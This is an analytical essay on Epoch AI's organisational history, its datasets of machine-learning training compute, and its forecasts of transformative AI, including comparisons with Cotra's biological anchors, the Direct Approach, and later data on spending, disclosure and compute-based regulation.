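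Epoch AI has since become more open. It now publishes its research by default, and in *Our Funding* it describes itself as neutral on whether advancing AI is good for the world.

### The first hires and the end of 2022

Epoch seems to have hired as many people in its summer round as it had planned to at most. A later version of its announcement lists four new full staff members. Keith Wynroe became research manager after working in quantitative finance and at the Forethought Foundation. Matthew Barnett, David Atkinson and Ben Cottier, who came from Rethink Priorities, became staff researchers. The page also lists Jenny Xiao, a doctoral candidate at Columbia University, as a research fellow, and Ege Erdil, an undergraduate at Middle East Technical University in Turkey, as technical adviser.

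These six and the seven founders make 13 people, the number of staff Epoch AI gave in its report on 2022. Several worked part-time, so the 13 were equivalent to nine full-time employees.

Epoch also used the report to ask for $6.07 million over two years, with about $2.64 million for the year from October 2023 and $3.42 million for the year after. These figures include a revision in February 2023, after some donations and changes to the budget. Epoch presumably already had enough money to last until the end of September 2023, since the request started in October.

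If the first grant had to cover the 15 months from July 2022 to September 2023, it provided about $1.6 million a year. Nine full-time employees at the advertised salaries would have cost between $540,000 and $720,000 a year, leaving a good deal for the sponsor's fee, other costs and further hiring. The new request was for about $3 million a year, nearly twice as much. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy granted $6.9 million, more than the total Epoch had requested.

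## How the data were used in forecasts of transformative AI

By early 2023 Epoch had measured the three inputs that Cotra had covered most briefly in the biological anchors report: the price of compute, spending on training runs, and the efficiency of algorithms. Epoch's rate of change matched Cotra's for price and was faster for spending and efficiency. The table gives yearly growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs).

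| Input | Biological anchors report, 2020 | Epoch, 2022 and 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Spending on a training run | 0.15 from 2025 on | 0.49 for all notable systems, 0.2 for large-scale ones |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.4 in image recognition |

Cotra's three rates together narrow the gap between affordable and necessary compute by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Epoch's rates narrow it by 1.0 a year, or by 0.7 with the slower rate for spending. PaLM's training compute was about ten orders of magnitude below Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. A gap of that size would take 25 years to close at Cotra's rates and 10 to 14 years at Epoch's, if spending can keep growing for that long.

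### Measuring price and spending

To estimate the trend in the price of compute, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu collected figures on 470 graphics chips (GPUs) from 2006 to 2021. They divided each chip's peak FLOP/s by its inflation-adjusted price and fitted a straight line to the logarithms. They found that performance per dollar had doubled every 2.45 years. This was close to the 2.5 years that Cotra had assumed, although her hardware figures were the ones she trusted least.

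The sample includes consumer graphics cards and the data-center chips that developers use for large training runs. NVIDIA doesn't publish prices for its data-center chips, so estimates of their prices rely on press releases, news articles and expert guesses. By those estimates, the older data-center chips gave about 2.5 times less performance per dollar than the trend line.

Spending is harder to measure because developers rarely disclose it. Ben Cottier, one of Epoch's first hires, calculated it from the compute dataset in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023):

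Cost = training compute / (peak FLOP/s per dollar × utilization rate × chip lifetime)

The denominator is the amount of computation that a dollar of hardware performs before its owner replaces it. Cottier assumed a utilization rate of 35% and a lifetime of two years, or about 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds. At the time of GPT-3, the trend line gave roughly 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar, so a dollar bought about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. At that rate, the 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3 would have cost about $700,000. Cottier got $1.1 million when using the price of the V100 chips that OpenAI trained it on instead of the trend line.

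Both figures are far below the outside estimate of $4.6 million that Sevilla and colleagues had cited. Cottier's figures cover only the purchase of chips, and leave out electricity (about 20% extra in GPT-3's case), networking equipment and cloud companies' profit. These omissions affect the growth rate much less, as long as they stay in proportion to the cost of the chips.

Cottier used the trend line to estimate the cost of 124 systems from 2009 to 2022, and found that spending grew by 0.51 orders of magnitude a year. For 48 systems whose NVIDIA chips he could identify, he used the prices of those chips instead and got 0.44. His combined estimate was 0.49, or about threefold a year, with a 90% interval of 0.37 to 0.56.

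The trend-line estimate of spending growth contains almost no new information, because it is calculated from the growth in training compute. A doubling time of 5.7 months for compute is 0.63 orders of magnitude a year, and subtracting the 0.12 that comes from cheaper chips leaves 0.51 for spending. The estimate therefore depends on the quality of the compute dataset, and any bias toward large recent models carries over into it. Sevilla made the same subtraction for Filan in 2024. He attributed about a fifth of the growth in compute to better hardware and most of the rest to developers' willingness to pay, with longer runs and less precise number formats contributing some.

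For large-scale systems, Cottier found that costs grew by only 0.2 OOMs a year, or 1.6-fold. This estimate used just 25 systems and had the same problems as the large-scale category itself. AlphaGo Zero was again an early outlier and, at an estimated $1.5 million, held the cost record for about four years. Cottier knew that the low rate couldn't last, because ordinary systems would soon cost more than the large ones, but still thought that spending on the largest systems was growing more slowly.

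Cottier used the low rate in his main forecast of when the most expensive training run would cost $233 billion. That was 1% of US GDP in 2021, a threshold he took from Cotra. Extrapolating from $3.27 million in 2022 at the rate for all systems gave 2032. His best guess was 2040, assuming $380 million in 2025 and growth of 0.2 OOMs a year. Cotra's assumptions, $1 billion in 2025 and a doubling every two years, give about 2041. The agreement isn't independent confirmation, because Cottier's own impression was 2036 before he adjusted it to an "all-things-considered view", and he cited Cotra's report as evidence that spending would slow down.

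Spending has since grown much faster than 0.2 OOMs a year. Epoch AI later put the growth for large-scale models at 2.4-fold a year, with the most advanced costing hundreds of millions of dollars. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated 3.5-fold growth a year, or 0.54 OOMs, slightly above Cottier's rate for all systems. His starting point of $380 million for 2025 looks about right, but at 3.5-fold a year it would reach $233 billion around 2030, a decade before his best guess. Chips have also improved a little faster than the old trend. Since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 0.17 OOMs more performance each year.

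### Why the growth rates matter

A millionfold increase in training compute is about 20 doublings. The table shows how long those doublings would take, starting from PaLM in April 2022, at each of the three doubling times from the earlier debate over compute growth. The last column gives the cost of the final run if PaLM's chips cost $3.2 million, as Cottier estimated, and performance per dollar keeps growing at 0.12 orders of magnitude a year.

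| Doubling time | Time needed | Year reached | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months (OpenAI, 2018) | 5.6 years | 2027 | $670 billion |
| 5.7 months (regular-scale models, 2022) | 9.5 years | 2031 | $230 billion |
| 9.9 months (large-scale models, 2022) | 16.4 years | 2038 | $34 billion |

The choice of growth rate moves the date by almost 11 years. A run of this size, 2.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, would exceed Cotra's lifetime anchor but fall short of her other five. Cost also limits how long each rate could last. At OpenAI's rate, the run would cost nearly three times the ceiling of 1% of GDP. With a doubling time of 5.7 months, spending would reach the ceiling just as compute completed its millionfold increase, so growth would have to slow in the early 2030s unless developers spent even more.

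### The 2022 projection and the record since

In 2022, Epoch AI made its first forecast from its own data, a projection of training compute. It assumed that compute would keep doubling every six months for a while, then gradually return to its old pace of doubling about every 20 months. To estimate when growth would slow, Epoch repeated a 2018 analysis by Ryan Carey of how long spending could grow faster than the economy, replacing OpenAI's estimate of compute growth with its own.

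| Scenario | Time for compute to become ten times cheaper | Fast growth lasts | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | 8 years | 75% |
| Middle | 7 years | 12 years | 20% |
| Bullish | 4 years | 18 years | 5% |

The weights were the team's best guesses, and they look too pessimistic compared with its own hardware data. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found a GPU trend in which prices fall tenfold about every eight years, which is much closer to the middle scenario than to the bearish one.

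Epoch then simulated 10,000 paths. Each used growth rates estimated from a random resample of the dataset and a random date for the return to slow growth. The growth rate in a given year was a weighted geometric mean of the fast rate and the slow one:

g = g_fast^w × g_slow^(1 − w), with w = exp(−(t − 2022)² / (2(r − 2022)²))

Here t is the year and r is the "reversion date", when the slow rate was supposed to have as much weight as the fast one. The weight w starts at 1 and falls smoothly. (At the reversion date it is actually 0.61, not one half as Epoch wrote, so the slowdown in the formula comes slightly later than the scenarios imply.)

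| Year | Largest training run, median (FLOP) | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2030 | 5 × 10²⁸ | 5 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| 2040 | 3 × 10³² | 2 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁴ |
| 2050 | 2 × 10³⁵ | 6 × 10³¹ to 7 × 10³⁸ |

Compute would pass the smallest of Cotra's anchors in August 2030, the middle of her range in August 2046 and the largest anchor in May 2072. The 95% interval for the middle date ran from 2039 to 2060. These dates leave out algorithmic progress, which would make them all earlier if it kept lowering the compute requirement. Epoch called the results "projections, not predictions", partly because it thought Moore's law might break down within a few decades.

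Four years later, the short-term part of the projection has done well. In a summary from the second half of 2026, Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is six times the median for 2025 and more than three times the top of the interval. Timing explains some of the gap, because the median projection more than triples each year. Interpolating between the 2025 and 2030 medians on a log scale gives about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for July 2025 and 9 × 10²⁶ for December 2026. Grok 4 was therefore about three times the projected level when it was released. If nobody has trained a larger model, the largest run is now at roughly half the projected level.

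That condition is uncertain, because laboratories have become secretive. Sevilla told Filan that companies' internal models might be two to four times larger than their released ones. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* casts doubt on a claim that xAI had already completed a 10²⁷ FLOP run, and cites other estimates closer to 10²⁶. In the same article, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, estimates that no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP will appear until 2027, about when the projection's median reaches that level.

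Daniel Kokotajlo, like Epoch, got the near future roughly right. Filan pointed out that Kokotajlo's short story about the years ahead, written around 2021, put the largest model of 2024 at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure Epoch later estimated for Gemini Ultra. Anyone who extended a roughly fourfold trend for three or four years would have come close.

The connection between the largest run and the most capable model has held up less well. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many of them far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that these included models that had advanced the frontier of capabilities. They therefore used less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN,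 2026), noted that McCandlish's statement, which covers most but not all of the year's models, leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

The 2022 projection left out algorithmic efficiency, so its dates for advanced AI could be decades too late even if its FLOP figures were right for every year. Epoch later estimated that algorithmic efficiency in image recognition had improved about three times as fast as Cotra had assumed, measured in orders of magnitude per year.

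### Models that take the requirement as given

The projection replaced only the supply side of Cotra's forecast and kept her anchors for the compute that transformative AI would need. Epoch's guide to the biological anchors report had explained where those anchors came from and how much weight each had, without proposing new ones.

Epoch also built an interactive version of a model by its adviser Tom Davidson. Davidson modeled the economic forces that drive trends in spending, chips and algorithms, whereas an extrapolation assumes those trends will continue until they reach some limit. In his model, as AI systems learn to do more kinds of work, they raise economic output, attract investment and take over part of the research on chips and algorithms, which makes the next systems arrive sooner. Past data can set the starting values, but this feedback determines what happens afterward.

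The model's main output is the speed of takeoff, which Davidson measured as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. The interactive version let readers change an assumption and see how the result changed. Trend data do not provide two of the most important assumptions, which are the compute required for AI that can do all the tasks and how much less is enough for AI that can do 20% of them.

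The same division appears in GATE, a more recent model of how AI automation would affect the economy, which Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch released in 2025. In GATE, the share of tasks that AI can do depends on "effective compute", the physical FLOP multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Epoch's data are used on the supply side, where estimates of hardware and algorithmic progress help set the model's starting point and growth. The effective compute needed to automate all tasks is a separate setting that users can change.

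### The Direct Approach

Epoch researchers Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) tried to derive the requirement instead of borrowing it. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, they objected that the biological anchors model had too many free variables and a range of more than 20 orders of magnitude. It also made no predictions about AI below human level, so nobody could test it on existing systems. Their alternative became known as the Direct Approach.

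"The Direct Approach" starts from the idea behind Alan Turing's imitation game. If an expert can't tell a model's work from a human professional's, the model must be at least as competent as the professional. Language models learn to imitate human text by predicting it. Barnett and Besiroglu asked how much compute it would take for a model to imitate that text so well that an expert couldn't tell the difference.

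They began with the scaling law that DeepMind had published along with Chinchilla:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L, N and D again stand for loss, parameters and training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its dataset grow, so L approaches E but never reaches it.

In information theory, the excess loss, L − E, can be interpreted as the average evidence each token gives an ideal judge about whether a person or the model wrote the text. With the constants that Epoch used, the formula gives an excess of about 0.23 for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

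Suppose the judge begins with even odds and keeps reading until 90% sure. On a logarithmic scale, 90% confidence is ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.2 units of evidence. The judge is right nine times in ten and wrong once in ten, so the average evidence toward the truth is (0.9 − 0.1) × 2.2, or about 1.76. Dividing by 0.23 gives roughly 8 tokens, so an ideal judge could recognize Chinchilla's writing within a sentence.

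Human judges are much slower, because they miss most of the statistical clues. Barnett and Besiroglu assumed that people need a constant multiple of the ideal judge's tokens, which they called the slowdown factor:

k = 1.76 × slowdown / (L − E)

The number k is the average length of text a person has to read to identify the model. In a poll of Epoch's staff, the median estimate of the slowdown was about 53, which puts Chinchilla's k at around 400 tokens, or a few paragraphs.

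The forecaster then chooses the k that a task requires. In chess, if a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program from another grandmaster, the program will pass as a grandmaster in almost any game, since very few games last that long. For transformative AI, the team used scientific papers, reasoning that a model that could write papers indistinguishable from real ones could probably automate research. An average paper has about 5,600 tokens.

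The last step works backward to the training compute. With a slowdown of 53 and a k of 5,600, the excess loss has to fall to about 0.017. Under the scaling law and the rule that training takes 6ND FLOP, the most compute-efficient mix of parameters and data reaches that loss with around 10³¹ FLOP. This is an upper bound, because a program can be competent without imitating people. A program can play Go superbly in a style that no human would use, and developers may find a way to automate science that takes less compute than imitating scientists.

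The compute estimate is extremely sensitive to k and the slowdown factor, both of which were guesses. Under the scaling law, the compute required grows as about the 6.5th power of k, and making either k or the slowdown factor ten times larger multiplies the requirement by about three million. The team's 80% interval for k ran from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and its 70% interval for the slowdown ran from about 10 to 290. Together these imply a 90% interval for compute of more than 20 orders of magnitude, so the Direct Approach is no more precise than the biological anchors that Barnett and Besiroglu criticized.

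Some of that range was already impossible, because developers had trained models with up to 10²⁵ FLOP and none was transformative. Cutting off everything below 10²⁵ would have left a distribution with a sudden jump at that point. The team instead assumed that transformative AI arrives at random, at a rate that rises with the compute in use, and updated on the years that had passed without it. This is one of the few places where the history of training runs affected the estimate of the requirement itself, and it only ruled out low values.

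Epoch AI combined the requirement with its trend data in an interactive model in 2023. For each year, the model multiplies three quantities:

Effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic progress

All three draw on Epoch's own research, and each growth rate eventually levels off. Transformative AI arrives in a simulation when effective compute exceeds the requirement. Because the Direct Approach gives an upper bound, Epoch also moved each requirement two-sevenths of the way toward 10²⁵ FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, so a requirement of 10³² became 10³⁰.

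The final version gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050, with a median of 2029. The early median depends heavily on which spending trend Epoch used. At first it used the trend for the largest training runs, with growth of 34% to 91% a year. In October 2023 it switched to the trend for all significant runs and raised the range to 146% to 246%. Using the midpoint of each range, the switch makes the largest run projected for 2029 more than 30 times as expensive. Spending data since then support the switch, although the technical appendix still lists the old numbers.

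Epoch said that the output shouldn't count as its authors' overall view, and the organization's other work supports this. Epoch's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* treats compute as the most important factor in AI progress but gives only a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2043.

### What a dataset of past models can't supply

Data on past models cannot show how much compute transformative AI requires, because none of those models was transformative. Better measurements of prices and spending give a more accurate date for reaching 10³⁰ or 10³⁵ FLOP, but they do not show whether either amount is the right one. The requirement is also much more uncertain than the growth rates. An error of 0.1 orders of magnitude a year in a growth rate adds up to one order of magnitude over a decade, while the plausible requirements span 20 orders of magnitude.

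Barnett and Besiroglu accepted that their estimate was speculative, but replied that experiments could reduce the uncertainty by several orders of magnitude, which they saw as an advantage over biological anchors. To measure the slowdown factor, they proposed showing volunteers a text one word at a time and asking them to stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. The volunteers would earn rewards for speed and for being right as often as they claimed. Researchers could then compare the volunteers with an ideal judge, whose performance can be calculated from the model's loss.

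They suggested learning about k by estimating the compute needed to match humans at tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, and comparing these estimates with the compute that developers had used.

If the experiment on the slowdown factor narrowed the factor's range from thirtyfold to threefold, its contribution to the uncertainty about compute would fall from more than nine orders of magnitude to about three. The games are less promising. They could help test whether the method gives sensible upper bounds, but not whether automating science requires coherence over 5,000 tokens or 200,000. The original scaling law also came from internet text, and applying it to scientific work at more than ten million times Chinchilla's compute is a long extrapolation.

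Changes in how developers train models have also made the Direct Approach harder to use. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which the Direct Approach depends on. He considers this loss a good guide to how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the loss isn't affected by the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A model could therefore become able to automate research while its pretraining loss was still well above the level the Direct Approach requires. The upper bound might still be correct, but it would be too loose to date the arrival of transformative AI.

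## What became of the spreadsheet, 2022 to 2026

Epoch's forecasts drew on a dataset that soon outgrew its spreadsheet. The Google sheet, Epoch AI's *Parameter, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning* (2022), is still online, but its title now begins with "deprecated" and a note directs readers to Epoch's website. The database there is free to download and reuse with credit. By late November 2026 it listed 3,731 models.

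| Date | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 139 | Systems with parameter counts |
| February 2022 | 123 | Systems with compute estimates |
| July 2022 | 238 | Models with parameter counts |
| May 2024 | 333 | Notable models since 2010 with compute estimates |
| June 2026 | 3,545 | All models |
| November 2026 | 3,731 | All models, including 2,377 with parameter counts and 1,429 with compute estimates |

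Much of this growth comes from a wider scope. The early spreadsheet held only systems the group considered notable. The database also includes models staff came across in other projects, such as research on AI for biology, and in July 2025 Epoch AI extended its documentation to cover them. Only 1,128 of the 3,731 entries meet the notability criteria, though that is almost five times the size of the whole dataset in July 2022.

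Recent language models make up about half of the database. In June 2026 it had 1,801 language models from 2018 onward, but only 131 from 2010 to 2018. Epoch AI calls its coverage before 2010 "quite sparse". The 215 models from that period come mainly from textbooks and reviews, not from a systematic search, so the estimate of slow growth in compute before deep learning is still based on little data.

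Paid staff have taken over from the volunteers. An automated search looks for new models every week, and staff add others from news coverage, company announcements and benchmark results. Prominent models usually get an entry within days, but minor ones can take months. Staff also use a language model to identify the number format of a training run, a detail that can change a compute estimate severalfold. In Epoch AI's test on 192 models, this step was wrong 4% of the time.

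### Inclusion rules and confidence labels

A model can enter the database if it learned from data, someone actually trained it, and reliable documentation exists. SNARC, a learning machine that Marvin Minsky built in the early 1950s, qualifies although it has no paper of its own. Minsky's dissertation on such machines doesn't, because it is entirely theoretical. An entry counts as notable if it meets any of these conditions:

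- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher
- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance of its time, usually on a recognized benchmark
- comparable historical significance
- comparable notability in the judgment of Epoch's staff

The citation threshold was 1,000 in 2021 and was still 1,000 in Epoch AI's 2024 documentation, the *Epoch Database Guide*. The threshold is now 5,000, but the public data page does not yet reflect the change.

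The cost criterion affects the trends more. Training cost rises with training compute, so a recent model can qualify as notable just for being large, while a model from 2012 could not because nobody spent $1 million on a training run then. This probably makes growth among notable models look somewhat faster than it was. The criterion doesn't affect trends for the ten largest models, but the documentation is inconsistent about that group too. The Epoch AI overview defines a frontier model as one of the ten largest at its release, while the Epoch AI list of data fields uses the five largest.

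Each entry also has one of three confidence labels, "confident", "likely" or "speculative", which Epoch has defined by 90% intervals since June 2024. The label describes whichever is least certain of compute, parameters and dataset size. An estimate that needs only a guess at the utilization rate can still be "confident", because typical rates for language models don't vary much. An estimate is "likely" if other details are ambiguous, and "speculative" if most of the inputs are guesses.

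A notes field records the reasoning. For Llama 2, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model from 2023, staff calculated compute in both standard ways. Counting operations gave 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP and using the chip-hours Meta reported gave 7.7 × 10²³, so they recorded a value in between. Few models have documentation this good. Only 23% of entries state the number of chips, and only 15% state the training time.

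Sevilla told Filan that Epoch dates each model by its release, because outsiders often don't know when training started. At fourfold growth a year, a delay of one month puts a model about 11% below the trend. The delay wouldn't affect the measured growth rate if it stayed constant, but it would if companies began to hold finished models back for longer.

### The loss of disclosure

In 2020, OpenAI published the training compute of GPT-3 to three significant figures. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it disclosed almost nothing about how it had made the model, and other leading developers became similarly secretive. Sevilla said this made him "a bit sad". He understood that the figures are useful to competitors, but thought the stakes were high enough that the public should know how much compute a given level of capability requires.

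Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field that uses Epoch's data, shows that reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years. Stanford HAI thinks these figures understate the real growth, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their largest models. Sevilla's volunteers chose to record parameter counts in 2021 because they were easy to find, but they are now among the hardest figures to get for the most important models.

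Compute is easier to estimate from outside, but the estimate still requires knowing either the chips and the training time or the parameters and the data. When both methods failed, Epoch used leaks, rumors and a third method based on test scores.

The third method uses the fact that models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks. Epoch's staff collect the scores of models whose compute they know and fit an S-shaped curve to the results for each benchmark. In its simplest form the curve is:

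s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log C − m)))

Here s is the score as a fraction between 0 and 1, C is training compute, and k and m are constants that the fit determines. Solving for compute gives:

log C = m + (1/k) × ln(s / (1 − s))

To estimate a model's unknown compute, the staff put its score on each available benchmark into the formula and take the median of the results. Using many benchmarks matters because a nearly solved one provides very little information about compute. An error of one percentage point in the score shifts log C about five times as much at a score of 95% as at 50%.

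Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute, leaving each out of the fit in turn. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Llama 3.1-405B, the estimate was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the true figure was 3.8 × 10²⁵. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 × 10²⁴, more than four times the true figure.

An overestimate like this is expected for a model with unusually efficient algorithms, since the method can't distinguish better algorithms from more compute. Epoch tries to limit the problem by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. But the test could only include models whose developers disclosed enough to calculate their training compute, and models from secretive laboratories may be more efficient still. Epoch doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which do much of their computation while answering, so their scores may relate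 differently to training compute.

### The estimate for Gemini Ultra

Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in December 2023, shows how the methods work together. Google trained it on TPUs, its own AI chips, but did not say how many. Data Center Dynamics could report only "a large fleet of TPUv4 accelerators".

Sevilla and his colleagues first estimated compute from the hardware that Google was likely to have. Outside reports implied a fleet of roughly 57,000 to 77,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 2.75 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At a utilization rate of 40%, the smaller fleet would perform in a month of 2.6 million seconds:

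57,000 × (2.75 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (2.6 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The larger fleet would perform about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month. The hardware estimate was about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or three to four months of training at these rates. Both the number of chips and the training time were guesses, and an error in either changes the estimate proportionally.

They then compared the benchmark scores that Google had published with Gemini Ultra to the scores and compute of earlier models, and worked out how much compute a model would need to do as well. This meant extrapolating, because few models of that size existed.

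The two results were similar, and Epoch settled on 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Sevilla described it as a guess that could be off by a factor of five, which gives a range from 10²⁵ to 2.5 × 10²⁶. This agreement is better evidence than the close match between operation counts and hardware estimates in 2022, because those two methods partly depended on each other, whereas here one estimate used chips and time and the other used test scores. But each estimate could easily have been wrong by a factor of two or more, so some of the agreement was luck.

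An error of a factor of five equals only a little more than a year of growth at the usual fourfold annual rate. It also doesn't change the conclusion of the comparison of growth rates since GPT-3. Doubling times of ten months and 3.4 months both give results outside Sevilla's range, while fourfold annual growth gives a result near the middle.

### How much of the frontier has an estimate

Epoch's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 entries. Of these, 25 (76%) have a compute figure, but only nine (27%) have one that Epoch grades as high-precision.

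| Developer | Models | High-precision figure | Low-precision or speculative figure | No figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Google | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| All others | 14 | 9 | 5 | 0 |

Epoch therefore has no high-precision estimate for any of the three companies with the strongest public models. The eight models without a figure include Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3. Epoch included them because they outperformed earlier models and their developers had enough chips for a training run of more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It also lists 22 other models that may exceed that amount.

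If some of the largest training runs have no compute figure, smaller ones take their places in the top ten and the growth trend can look too slow. Estimates based on benchmark scores tend to be too high for newer models, because better algorithms let them reach the same score with less compute. For this reason, Epoch didn't apply this method to Gemini 2.0 Pro.

Staff sometimes estimate a figure for one model by comparing it with similar models. Their figure for Claude Opus 4 relies partly on a comparison with GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Such estimates stay close to what analysts already expect, so they make the trend look smoother and could hide a change in it.

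Even fairly large errors of this kind would change the overall growth rate only slightly. If the figures at the end of a six-year series were all double the true values and those at the beginning were right, the slope would be wrong by about 0.05 orders of magnitude a year. Estimated growth of fivefold a year would then be about 4.5-fold, which is within the interval Epoch gives. Short-term changes are much harder to detect, and so are trends in details that few developers report. Epoch had data on only 38 frontier language models for its study of how long training runs last.

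### Chips, clusters and data centers

Companies can hide a training run more easily than a data center that uses as much electricity as a city. Epoch has built companion datasets on AI's physical infrastructure, which give other ways to check what developers could have done.

The hardware catalog lists the speed and price of more than 170 AI chips. Another dataset, which at first covered 2019 to 2025, lists more than 500 computing clusters, or groups of chips that work together. For the largest data centers, staff use satellite images and construction permits to estimate power capacity, computing power and completion dates. The largest data center in Epoch AI's summary is a site in New Carlisle that Amazon built for Anthropic. It has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, the NVIDIA chip Epoch uses as its unit.

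In 2026 Epoch added estimates of chip sales and of which companies own and use the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s (90% interval 1.3 to 2.2 million), Google DeepMind about 1.6 million, and Anthropic about 1.2 million.

These figures help in estimating how much compute laboratories use beyond their final training runs, which was never possible from the model database. OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and development and serving its products. The figures are less useful for estimating the compute used to train a single model. A laboratory with a million H100s could run dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once, so its total capacity sets only a very loose limit on any one of them.

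In January Epoch AI (2026) announced that it would concentrate its model database on the leading developers and pay less attention to other models. That makes sense with limited staff, but the database will become a worse record of ordinary models, which the 2022 paper needed to show that AlphaGo Zero was unusual.

### The call to report compute

In 2023 the group asked researchers to supply the missing numbers themselves. *Please Report Your Compute*, an opinion piece in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, points out that none of the award-winning papers at three leading conferences in 2021 gave an unambiguous compute figure. It recommends that every paper state the total FLOP of the final training run and the number format. It calls training time and hardware alone "not an acceptable substitute", since readers would still have to guess the utilization rate.

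The piece argues that compute figures let other researchers judge what a replication would need and separate the effect of a new method from the effect of more compute. Governments could also use compute to decide which models need special review, because developers know it before a model is finished, when its abilities and risks are still hard to judge. The piece also recommends that the makers of machine learning software build in automatic measurement, because Hobbhahn's experiments had shown that the existing tools were unreliable.

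There is little sign that the call changed what researchers publish. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) covers 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. Only 16.5% gave the number of GPUs used, and 24% gave the type. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined 240 language-processing papers that mentioned their GPUs. Only 38% gave any information about how much the GPUs were used, such as running time, and that information was too varied to combine into a common measure.

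Researchers often seem willing to share hardware details when asked. In a survey covering 312 of the foundation-model papers, researchers gave the number of GPUs for 288, although only 172 of the papers reported it. People who answer a survey about compute are probably more open than average. Conferences that required authors to report hardware also received more of these details, which suggests that requiring disclosure works better than requesting it.

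CVPR, the largest annual conference on computer vision, tried such a rule in 2026 by requiring a compute form with every submission. The mandatory part covers only hardware, and authors may withhold even that if they explain why. The organizers publish only anonymized results, so the forms can't fill gaps in a database of named models. Their guidelines don't mention Epoch's call.

A stricter conference rule would do little to change what frontier developers disclose. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models that Epoch recorded for 2025, and universities produced one. The largest developers usually announce their models on their own websites, where conference rules don't apply. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on an index of developers' openness fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in 2025, and that compute was among the main things developers left out.

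### Who relies on the data

Our World in Data still charts Epoch's figures for parameters and compute. Stanford's AI Index uses the database more extensively. The Index's 2026 edition takes its whole section on notable models from a copy dated February 12, 2026. The section's comparison of countries lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea.

These counts depend more on the database being complete than the trend lines do. A missing model hardly affects a growth rate but lowers a country's total by one, and Epoch's staff find models by watching the developers and benchmarks they already know. Stanford HAI warns that the dataset is not a census and that totals change as Epoch adds older models. It still reports that fewer notable models came out in 2025 than in 2024, though the total in its chart by type of access falls only from 98 to 95.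 Since Epoch can take months to add less prominent models, a copy from February can't show that the number fell.

Governments use training compute to decide which models to regulate. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Heim, one of Epoch's founders, and Koessler defended this approach in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), arguing that compute is currently the best measure for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny.

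Epoch's involvement is best documented in Europe. Sevilla and Heim co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. It discusses how certain a regulator should be that a model exceeds the threshold, and proposes reviewing the threshold regularly. The European Commission (2025) presented it as one of six studies to inform how the Act is applied. Epoch also did paid consulting in 2025 for the EU AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute. All this came after the Act took effect in August 2024, so it is evidence that Epoch influenced how officials apply the threshold, not how they chose it.

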